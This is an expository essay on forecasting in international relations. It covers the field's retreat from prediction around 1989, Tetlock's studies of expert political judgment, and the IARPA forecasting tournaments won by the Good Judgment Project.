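- Forecasts would strengthen the powerful.
- It is possible to predict without understanding.
- A forecast would change what it forecasts.
- Important social change is too slow for forecasts to capture.

He answers each objection. The first is that the world is unpredictable, and he replies that people who say so study it anyway. None of the objections is that IR was wrong about the Soviet Union. The events of 1989 could have encouraged only the first, but people held that view long before then.

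Some schools of theory have little use for forecasts in the first place. In *Not Everyone Will Be Taken into the Future?*, Istomin (2024) finds that normative theories (about how states ought to act) and interpretive theories (about what their actions mean to participants) fit poorly with prediction. Scholars who do try to explain events are ambivalent about prediction, and they justify their reluctance by claiming that social interaction is unpredictable in principle. Istomin points out that they still draw conclusions about how the world works, which they could test against future events.

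### Forecasting had thinned out before the Wall fell

Forecasting was a small but active specialism in the 1970s, and had grown partly out of the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s Jeffrey Milstein, a graduate student at Stanford, collected figures on troop numbers, bombing sorties, casualties, defections from the Viet Cong, and support for the war in the United States and South Vietnam. He built statistical models of how these affected one another and used computer simulations to predict how the war would escalate. According to Ward, many academics and policymakers read Milstein's working papers before he published the work as a book in 1974.

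That was also the year of Choucri's article on forecasting, and in 1978 she and Thomas Robinson edited a whole volume on the subject. In 1979 John Freeman and Brian Job published an article in *International Studies Quarterly* on what would make a forecast in IR scientific, and Singer and Michael Wallace edited *To Augur Well*, a book on early warning signs of conflict. Then much less appeared. Ward lists forecasting work from the 1970s to 2014, and counting his examples by decade gives the following:

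| Period | Works on Ward's list | Works per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1980s | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1990s | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2000s | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2010–2014 | 8 | 1.6 |

The list has six works from 1974 to 1980 and only one, by Gurr and Lichbach in 1986, from 1981 to 1995. If these dates reflect what scholars were doing, the decline began about nine years before the Wall fell. The number of works recovered afterwards, first among quantitative scholars, whose methods Gaddis had criticised most sharply.

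These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If scholars had produced forecasting work at the same rate in the 1970s and the 1980s, seven works would still split five to two or more in favour of the 1970s about 23% of the time. The two works from the 1980s and three from the 1990s are as even a split as five works allow. One of the five works from the 1970s, by Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal, presents a statistical method for testing predicted relationships in data and isn't about the future. The list is also incomplete. It leaves out Bueno de Mesquita's 1984 article on Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini and his co-written 1985 book on the future of Hong Kong, which would bring the 1980s up to four.

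So the list offers only weak evidence that forecasting declined in the 1980s, and no evidence that it collapsed after 1989, because little forecasting was left by then.

There is better evidence that people in the field noticed a decline at the time. Much of the work on early warning in the 1970s used event data, which are news reports coded to record who did what to whom, and the US Defense Department paid for a good deal of it. Stephen Andriole and Gerald Hopple published an article about that programme, *The Rise and Fall of Event Data*, in 1984, five years before the surprise of 1989, so that surprise can't be what ended the Pentagon's interest.

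### The bold forecasts that journals kept printing

*International Security* kept publishing forecasts when the Cold War ended. Lynn-Jones, its managing editor from 1987 to 1991, had the main responsibility for reading submissions and choosing reviewers. He recalls in *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance* that as the Soviet Union weakened and then fell apart, the journal ran several seminal articles that used theory to predict the main features of the world to come. In his account, the end of the Cold War made theory more welcome in the journal. Much of its earlier content had compared American and Soviet forces, but theorists were now eager to answer open questions about alliances, democracy and American strategy.

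Mearsheimer's article came out in the summer of 1990, less than a year after the Wall fell. The condition for his main forecast never fully held, but some of what surrounded it can be checked. He doubted that the European Community could keep the peace by itself, and expected its members to grow suspicious of one another without a Soviet threat or an American protector. They signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and launched the euro in 1999, although American troops were still there, so this counts only partly against him. He also thought nuclear weapons would probably spread in Europe, and recommended that the West manage the process by letting Germany have them. That September, Germany renewed its promise not to acquire any. He did better on Ukraine. In a 1993 article for *Foreign Affairs* he argued that it should keep the nuclear weapons it had inherited, because it couldn't hold off Russia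 without them and the West wouldn't defend it. Ukraine agreed to give them up in 1994, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. (*Foreign Affairs* does not use peer review, so this article tells us nothing about reviewers.)

Waltz's *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), also in *International Security*, forecast a world of four or five great powers, with Japan, China, and either Germany or a united Europe joining the United States and Russia. He thought Japan would probably acquire nuclear weapons, since a rich country that chose not to be a great power would be an anomaly. He wrote that NATO's days were not numbered, "but its years are." China has become a great power. Japan and Germany have not built nuclear weapons, and NATO grew from 16 members in 1993 to 32 in 2024.

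Waltz returned to the subject in the same journal in 2000. He admitted that he had expected NATO to dwindle and eventually disappear, but said that in a basic sense he had been right, because it no longer guaranteed its members' security against any particular adversary. He still expected a new balance of power to form, but because he said theory could not be used to predict when, no observation could count against that forecast.

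Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), also in *International Security*, forecast that American dominance would give way to a world of several great powers between 2000 and 2010. In 2010 the United States still accounted for more than 40% of the world's military spending, and most scholars thought it had no equal. The journal had already published his follow-up, *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006). An author could make a bold forecast there and publish on the same question again, even if the forecast went badly or remained in doubt.

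All three forecasters were realists, and Waltz and Mearsheimer were already famous, so a junior scholar may not have been treated the same way. *International Security* is also unusual. Lynn-Jones calls it essentially the only academic journal that publishes policy-relevant work on international security, and he attributes this partly to its being based in a school of public policy at Harvard and to an editorial team that has changed little over four decades. He cites a 2020 comparison of security journals by Jack Hoagland and colleagues, who found that it prints more articles with explicit policy recommendations than any other.

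Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues that we have to treat a policy prescription as a prediction, because it is a claim about what will happen if a government acts on it. An author who urges the United States to bring its troops home from Europe must believe something about what Europe would then look like. On this view, a journal that prints hundreds of recommendations has printed hundreds of forecasts, almost none in a form that anyone could score.

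Other journals print predictions too. For *Академические практики прогнозирования в международных отношениях* ("Academic forecasting practices in international relations"), Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues (2018) collected 160 predictive articles from leading IR journals for the years 2006 to 2015. A larger team that included Wohlforth returned to the argument of Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber in *International studies in an unpredictable world* (Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues, 2021). It found that a growing number of articles offered predictions, but that only a small share concerned a concrete situation, and fewer still a definite period. This pattern fits a field that is comfortable with theoretical predictions and general claims but reluctant to say what will happen in a given place by a given year. It doesn't show whether the reluctance came from authors or reviewers.

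### What is known about reviewers

No known survey covers how IR reviewers treat forecasts, and no known rejection figures list forecasts separately. Researchers therefore have to rely on what editors have said about reviewing in general.

In 2003, two editors of a German IR journal gave an unusually frank account of its peer review. Three outside scholars reviewed each manuscript, and the editors had rarely overruled them. When reviewers agreed at all, they tended to ask the author to rewrite and resubmit, which spared them from taking responsibility for the decision. The editors said that reviewers were fairly often biased towards their own school of thought. They thought that younger authors might be playing safe because their work would be judged by senior scholars who had fought to establish the current research agendas. They complained that outsiders could learn almost nothing about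 how journals reach decisions, and suggested that journals publish more detailed figures.

Their main worry was that reviewing had closed the discipline off from questions that mattered to the public. They wrote that scholars make their reputations in the leading journals through theory. Ward, from the opposite end of the field, makes the same complaint. He says that virtually every article in security studies has a theory section, and that critics pillory empirical studies whose theory is weak or missing. A manuscript whose main contribution is a forecast, such as a 30% chance of war by a certain date, would do badly by that standard, even with a reviewer who had no objection to forecasts.

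The two German editors also provide the nearest thing to a direct link between 1989 and the people who decide what gets published. They noted that scholars had foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001 no better than the fall of the Berlin Wall, and they recalled how helpless the discipline had seemed when the Cold War ended. Much like Bernstein and his colleagues, they concluded that the future is open and that scholars should sketch possible paths instead of forecasting one. Their own scenarios ranged from renewed rivalry among several great powers to a long struggle between the United States and al-Qaeda. So at least two editors connected the failure of 1989 to a preference for scenarios over forecasts. But they were calling for journals to take more risks, and they said nothing about rejecting a manuscript because it contained a forecast.

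Even a large collection of old reviewer reports might mislead us about why reviewers objected to forecasts. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve articles that well-regarded psychology journals had published two or three years earlier, replaced the authors' names and universities with invented ones, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it. Three journals noticed. Eight of the other nine rejected the article, often citing serious methodological flaws. The reviewers knew the supposed authors' affiliations, which IR reviewers usually don't. Still, their written reasons were evidently not the whole explanation, and the same could be true of a reviewer who objected to a forecast.

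If anything, the reviewer's question that Ray and Russett printed in their footnote is evidence against wariness of forecasts, since the journal published their article.

### Which explanation the dates favour

The dates suggest that the preference for explanation over forecasting began before 1989, though that year's events may have strengthened it. Waltz had set out his version by 1979, and the Pentagon's early-warning work had declined by 1984, both before the Wall fell. After 1989, *International Security* printed more theory-based forecasts, and the quantitative work that Ward lists grew from the late 1990s onwards. The most cited article against prediction, by Bernstein and his colleagues, came out in 2000, just before the busiest period on Ward's list.

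Waltz's influence is only part of that older preference, since the reward for theory that Ward and the German editors describe would have discouraged forecasts even if he had never written about prediction. Funding probably mattered too. Forecasting was busiest in the 1970s, when the Defense Department paid for it, and again in the 2000s and 2010s, when US defence and intelligence agencies funded several large projects.

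The surprise of 1989 could also have reduced forecasting indirectly, by changing which theories scholars used. Constructivists gained ground in the 1990s partly because realists had struggled to explain the Soviet retreat, and many constructivists do the interpretive kind of work that Istomin finds hard to combine with prediction. A department that hired more of them would produce fewer forecasts even if its scholars and reviewers had grown no warier of forecasts.

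Later scholars have found other reasons to doubt prediction. The political scientist Jarrod Hayes competed in a forecasting tournament where the best forecasters could see only a short way ahead. Writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, he concluded that IR might largely have to give up prediction. But he also thought the field still saw prediction as the ideal proof of a theory, even though few theories could meet that standard.

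A historian could test the direct version of the claim using a few journals' reviewer reports from about 1985 to 1995 and a count of the submissions that made a forecast. If reviewers had become warier, journals would have rejected forecasts more often after 1989 than before, relative to other manuscripts from the same years. Authors who had become warier would have submitted fewer forecasts.

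## What did Tetlock's study of expert political judgment find?

Philip Tetlock began scoring political experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s, when pundits disagreed about the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. His first forecasters answered before Gorbachev became Soviet leader. By the time he finished, Gorbachev was appearing in Pizza Hut commercials, Tetlock recalled in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with the radio show Knowledge at Wharton. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

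Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, including academics, journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. Only some of them were IR scholars, so the study is indirect evidence about the field. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he asked for forecasts inside and outside each expert's own subject, which let him check whether specialists did better than outsiders.

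Accounts of the book disagree about how many forecasts Tetlock collected. A review of *Superforecasting* (2015), the popular book he later wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives 82,361. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* gives roughly 28,000, and Ward gives about 25,000. The two larger figures probably describe the same data, because most questions had three possible outcomes, each needing its own probability, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

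The three outcomes were usually that something would stay much the same, go up or go down. Experts gave each a probability on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 1, mostly for one, three or five years ahead. Tetlock compared their scores with those of several mechanical forecasting methods. One gave every outcome the same probability, the "dart-throwing chimp" of popular accounts. Others always forecast the base rate or assumed that the recent past would continue. The most complex were statistical models that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities.

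### Overconfident, but better than chance

Tetlock calls overconfidence his major finding. Events that the experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. According to the review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not.

Journalists often summed this up by comparing the experts to a chimp. The science writer Jonah Lehrer claimed that a chimp would have beaten "the vast majority of professionals", because they chose the right answer less than 33% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the experts were giving probabilities, and even if the average expert had done worse than chance, that wouldn't mean the vast majority had. *Superforecasting offers a vigorous argument for common sense*, in Maclean's, makes the milder claim that experts were on average no more accurate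 than a chimp.

The figures that sound most damning are in fact evidence that the experts knew something. Their sure things happened 73% of the time and their near-impossibilities 15% of the time. If a chimp had thrown darts to decide which events to call certain and which impossible, both groups would have happened about equally often. (Part of the gap takes little expertise, since anyone who knows that most governments survive the year can call their survival nearly certain.)

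It is possible to know something and still score no better than chance. Suppose a forecaster says 90% for a set of yes-or-no events and 70% of them happen, as in Tetlock's main finding. Her average Brier score is

$$0.7 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25$$

She would have got the same score by saying 50% every time. The events she picked were more likely than a coin toss, but her overconfidence cancelled out what she gained from picking them. Tetlock therefore measured calibration separately from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, which a chimp lacks.

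In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) flatly deny that the book showed experts to be no better than chimps, and blame reviewers for exaggerating. But *Superforecasting* itself gives the punch line as "the average expert was roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee", before warning that averages can mislead. *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, by Tetlock and Gardner, treats chance as a baseline that some people can't beat.

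Specialists struggled to do better than people from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Jason Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that rules that continued the recent past beat the experts, and that the statistical models beat them by far more. Tetlock's explanation is that people expect more change in the short run than there is, which gives an advantage to rules that predict little change.

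The main study had no data on forecasts beyond five years, so its findings don't show whether those forecasts fail. They also don't show that expertise is useless for purposes other than forecasting. Tetlock thinks political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock asked his experts questions about how they thought and used their answers to place them on a scale from hedgehog to fox. A hedgehog applies a single idea, such as free markets, socialism or environmental collapse, to every problem. A fox combines many smaller ideas, some of which conflict, and doubts that any theory explains everything. The terms come from Isaiah Berlin, who sorted thinkers into these two types using the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing.

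Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. According to Jason Collins, this was the only distinction between experts that clearly affected accuracy. An expert's politics made little difference, and neither did whether she was a realist or thought that international institutions constrain states. That should interest IR scholars, who spent much of the 1990s arguing over which school had failed in 1989.

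Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock asked experts how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was. Once the outcome was known, he could calculate how far they ought to have moved. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view, and then something happens that had a 20% chance if she was right and a 60% chance if her rival was. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to

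$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.57$$

In another summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up about 67% sure of her view and a typical hedgehog about 76%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident instead.

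Hedgehogs have occasional triumphs, but they also make many wrong predictions of extreme events, such as a global depression or a nuclear attack by a developing country, according to a summary of a talk by Tetlock (Long Now Foundation, 2007). Tetlock says television rewards this habit, because a producer would rather book an expert who is sure there will be a coup in Saudi Arabia than one who thinks the status quo will probably last.

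### How experts explained their misses

Experts whose forecasts had failed seldom concluded that they had misunderstood the situation. Tetlock collected their usual explanations:

- The conditions for the forecast were never met.
- An outside shock nobody could have foreseen got in the way.
- The event nearly happened.
- It will still happen, only later.
- Politics is too unpredictable for the failure to mean anything.
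- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite one would have been more dangerous.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

An expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could say that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Tetlock's 1998 paper on these defences is subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Experts whose forecasts came true rarely volunteered that they had been lucky or that the outcome had almost gone the other way. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, though foxes did this less.

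Any of these explanations may be true in a given case. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Paul Poast defends Mearsheimer's forecast of renewed instability in Europe on the grounds that its condition was not met, and calls it "actually quite accurate". That goes too far, since an untested forecast can't count as accurate or inaccurate. Tetlock objected that experts used such explanations mainly when they had been wrong.

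### Borders and nuclear weapons, 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked two small groups for longer forecasts, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 people judged which of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list, and also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success.

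India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including South Sudan's secession and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory. The researchers classified people as specialists mainly if they said they had worked or written on the topic, and compared them with the other well-educated forecasters. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

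| Topic | Years ahead | Always the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column uses the actual frequency of events, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997, so beating it is harder than it looks. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. They gave the countries that did acquire weapons an average 25-year probability of 72%, compared with 52% from non-specialists, and gave the other countries 9%, compared with 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else.

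Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead on both proliferation and borders, but about 2.5 times faster for borders. Discrimination held up better than the Brier scores suggest. One measure of it is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would do this half the time. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), their reply to commentators, Tetlock and his colleagues report that proliferation specialists did so 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25. Non-specialists fell from 93% to 89%, and on borders accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

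These figures are impressive, but they rest on three countries. The 42 questions about nuclear status had five positive answers over 25 years, and Pakistan and North Korea account for four of them because they appeared in both rounds. The researchers tested the specialists' advantage on 126 average scores, but these cover much the same countries at three distances in time, so they provide less independent evidence than 126 separate cases would. The researchers acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise and a rushed schedule. Forecasters had about a minute per country, and the scale had no option between 0 and 10%, which led them to answer zero 65% of the time.

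Tetlock and his colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. In that projection, border forecasts stop beating a constant forecast of 50% after a little more than 50 years, while proliferation specialists still beat it after a century. But a constant 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. Forecasting 0% for every country's nuclear status would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, less than half the score for always saying 50% (lower is better).

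In 1997 the researchers also asked about the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat. The specialists' estimates averaged 5% over ten years and 40% over a hundred, which is about what a constant risk implies, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. The others averaged 13% over ten years, which at a constant rate would come to about 75% over a century, but they said 42%. No nuclear weapon was used in combat before 2022, so the specialists had the better scores. If one had been used before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Tetlock and his colleagues warn that a surprise can make the best forecasters score worse than less expert people who took seriously a danger the best had dismissed. Even a century of scores without a catastrophe would be little evidence of who had judged its probability correctly.

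Three political scientists commented on the study. Daniel Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, argued that expertise helps when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. For example, building a nuclear bomb takes certain materials, skills and motives, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Poast similarly suggested that people who only read the news overestimate how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon. Treisman also said that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict in the long run than in the short run.

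Etel Solingen, who studies why states do or don't seek nuclear weapons, suspected that the non-specialists had reasoned like structural realists. If states must protect themselves and can't rely on their allies, then many rich states with dangerous neighbours should want the bomb. Tetlock and his colleagues checked eight such states and found that the non-specialists gave six of them, all but Germany and Iran, higher probabilities than the specialists did. That supports her a little, though nobody had asked the non-specialists whether they were realists. They also gave lower probabilities than the specialists did to the three countries that built weapons, so they may simply have known less about each country and given them all more similar probabilities.

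### The book as a weapon against political science

On 24 June 2012 the New York Times printed "Political Scientists Are Lousy Forecasters", by Jacqueline Stevens, herself a political scientist. The House of Representatives had voted that May to stop the National Science Foundation from funding political science, and Stevens had some sympathy with the vote. She cited Gaddis's charge about the Cold War and Tetlock's chimp. So at least one prominent critic combined the two embarrassments, as the common account says IR's reviewers did. But she was writing about public funding and mainly criticizing statistical research, not discussing whether journals should print forecasts.

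Tetlock and his colleagues list her article among those that exaggerated how badly experts had done. Using the book this way is also a problem because statistical models made the most accurate forecasts in the study. That result gives only limited support to statistical research, since the models mostly projected past trends forward and did little to test theories of politics. The book gave better grounds for doubting experts who forecast from intuition than for cutting off funding to people who build models.

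Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for Britain to leave the European Union, cited the book in 2016 as a reason to doubt the many experts who opposed leaving. His argument lacked a better alternative to the experts, because Tetlock showed that base rates and models could beat them but not that politicians could.

Others thought the poor record was a reason to forecast more. In *Predicting International Affairs*, Charles Miller, a lecturer at the Australian National University, concedes that wars and coups are rare and that leaders change their behaviour in response to predictions. But he argues that anyone who gives up on prediction still has to choose a policy, and that doing nothing has consequences too. He rejects preparing for the worst case as an alternative, because it would justify Australia in building nuclear weapons against an unlikely invasion. He wants experts to make public forecasts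 that others can check, even if some of them end up looking foolish.

The US intelligence community drew the same lesson and began funding much larger forecasting tournaments in 2011. Tetlock's research group entered one of them. No known reviewer report cites his book as a reason to reject a forecast. The book also came out too late to explain why forecasting had become scarce by the 1980s.

### IR scholars as forecasters

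Polls by the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary come closer to testing IR scholars themselves. In the last week of February 2014, TRIP asked them whether Russia would intervene militarily in Ukraine. Only about 14% said yes, and Russian forces were already taking over Crimea as the poll closed. When TRIP asked a similar question in the weeks before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, a majority expected Russia to use force. The later question was easier, because Russia had already massed troops on the border and the US government was publicly warning of an attack.

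These polls don't allow a Brier score, because TRIP offered only yes, no and don't know as answers. The share who said yes isn't a probability either. If every scholar in 2014 had put the chance of intervention at 40%, all of them could reasonably have answered no, and the poll would have recorded 0%. One question is also too few to judge forecasting skill, even if hundreds of people answer it. To find out whether IR scholars are good forecasters, TRIP would have to ask the same people for probabilities on many questions over several years.

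Even a long record of that kind might be weak evidence about IR theory. In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), Tetlock argues that critics have been unfair to fault IR theories for not producing forecasts that could prove them wrong. These theories describe what happens if everything else stays equal, which it almost never does in world politics. He therefore thinks we learn little about whether neorealism is true from how well a neorealist forecasts. But when theorists join a debate about what a government should do, he considers it reasonable to ask about their record, because it helps us judge how far to trust their claims about what each option would lead to.

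The distinction is useful in a case like Waltz's. His theory set no dates, but he also forecast NATO's decline, and anyone advising on NATO enlargement in the 1990s had good reason to care how his forecasts of that kind had turned out. The distinction also partly answers Gaddis, since a theory that set no dates could not have specified 1989.

Tetlock may be too lenient in judging the theories, though. One neorealist's bad forecasts could come from her own poor judgment, but if fifty neorealists and fifty of their rivals answered the same hundred questions, individual talent would largely average out. A consistent gap in accuracy between the two groups would then be some evidence about the theories, at least on subjects where the theories had shaped the answers.

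## Did geopolitical forecasting tournaments and conflict models change the field?

The intelligence services, rather than IR departments, ran the largest test of whether people can forecast politics. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based teams compete to forecast world events. The teams answered the same questions, about subjects such as the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe, and IARPA compared their Brier scores. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. In his earlier study, Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity and named no winners, but this time he wanted to find out how accurate forecasts could get.

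### How the Good Judgment Project won

The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Most participants were American men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), also from the project, covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. They knew more about politics than the general population, and the better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, better informed and more open-minded.

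The project randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions to compare their effects. Some received 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others received 45 minutes of training in scenarios, which taught them to imagine more possible futures and not to expect too much change. Some worked alone, while others debated the questions in online teams.

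Probability training helped more than scenario training, and scenario training helped more than none. Bernstein and his colleagues had recommended scenarios as the alternative to forecasting, although they meant something more elaborate than a 45-minute course. The differences were small. In the first year, people who worked alone averaged 0.36 in the middle weeks of a question if they had probability training, and 0.40 if they had scenario training or none.

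These scores use Brier's original scale, on which always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.5. The table shows second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
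| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

All the forecasters did better as a question's deadline approached and news came in. Untrained people working alone started out barely better than a coin toss. The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as the untrained people were in its last.

The superforecasters were the best 60 people from the first year, about 2% of the total, whom the project put into five elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they stayed accurate for two years in a row. If their first-year success had been luck, their scores should have slipped back towards the average the next year, which some experts the project consulted had expected. So forecasting politics a few months ahead is at least partly a skill.

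It is harder to say how much of their skill the superforecasters brought with them. The project gave them a flattering title and talented teammates at the same time. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in the ordinary teams, and people who keep returning to a question will catch more of the news. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, acknowledge that they don't know how well the superforecasters would have done without the label, or ordinary forecasters with it.

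The project then combined the individual forecasts. Its best method gave more weight to people with good records, less weight to old forecasts, and finally pushed the result away from 50%. The last step looks like cheating, but there is a reason for it. Suppose two people start out thinking an event is as likely as not, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves her to 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7 to 3, by themselves:

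$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} = \frac{49}{9}, \qquad \frac{49}{49+9} \approx 0.84$$

If both forecasters had read only the same newspaper article, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. How much to adjust it therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and the project used earlier results to tune the adjustment.

The Good Judgment Project's best method beat the average of a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and teamwork with roughly 10% each, and the statistical methods used to combine forecasts with a further 35% over an unweighted average. So the largest gain came from methods that a journal editor or a ministry could apply to any group of forecasters. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, and the Good Judgment Project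 continued until 2015, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

### Did the forecasters beat the experts?

Ward, summarising the tournament for readers in security studies, wrote that pooled forecasts from trained people beat subject-matter experts by about 50%. The project's two main papers from 2014 report margins of 60% over untrained volunteers and 40% over rival researchers, but none over experts.

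The closest thing to a comparison with experts involves a prediction market that the US intelligence agencies ran for their own staff, who bet points instead of money. In the tournament's third year, IARPA's programme manager compared this market with the project's pooled forecasts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market over 139 questions. They also say that nobody has directly compared the superforecasters with intelligence analysts, despite the well-known claim that superforecasters beat analysts with access to secrets by 30%. That claim goes back to a newspaper column from November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had been settled, and they don't know where the columnist got the figure.

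The research consultancy Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, thinks that part of the volunteers' 34.7% advantage over the analysts came from how the two sides combined their forecasts. When the volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two groups did about equally well, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The project's researchers had also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although they replied that several of their other methods came within 2% of it. A commenter on Arb's essay added that we can't tell how far the analysts' market reflected expertise, because a specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been guessing at the price of the rouble.

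Ward also wrote that prediction markets do significantly better than experts. A 2018 study found the analysts' prediction market more accurate than the agencies' written reports, but the comparison relied on readers' guesses of the probability each report implied, because reports seldom contain numbers. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), David Mandel objected that the market's users were a small, self-selected group who probably liked forecasting and were good at it. He also found that the guesses of readers who were better forecasters made the reports look more accurate, though this is weak evidence because there were only five readers.

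The tournaments show that careful amateurs can roughly match professionals with access to secret information, and that pooling forecasts improves accuracy a great deal. They did not test IR scholars. Nobody has entered a crowd of IR scholars, so we don't know whether one would beat either group.

### What rounding costs

The tournament did answer one old complaint, that putting numbers on politics gives an illusion of precision. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 of the project's forecasts to measure how much accuracy is lost through such vagueness.

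They rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened. Take a forecaster who says 95% and is well calibrated. On the scale from 0 to 1 she can expect to score 0.0475. If an editor makes her choose between low, medium and high, her 95% becomes the middle of the top third, 83.3%, and her expected score rises to about 0.061, which is 29% worse. These are the average losses they found:

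| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, as US intelligence now recommends | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three, like "high confidence" | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, like "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look absurdly large because their scores were so close to zero. A calibrated forecaster who says 99% can expect to score about 0.01. Rounding her forecast to 83.3% raises her expected score to 0.034, a loss of nearly 250%, though she would still be one of the better forecasters. The median losses are much smaller than the averages, at 55% for three categories and 142% for two.

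I think the first row matters as much as the others. Most people's forecasts lose almost no accuracy when expressed in seven well-defined phrases, so a scholar who dislikes percentages could write "very likely" and publish a key. Forecasts lose much more accuracy with phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not, and much IR writing is no more specific. Friedman and colleagues also found that training, teamwork and practice were associated with a greater ability to make fine distinctions, while education and numeracy made little difference after accounting for forecasting skill.

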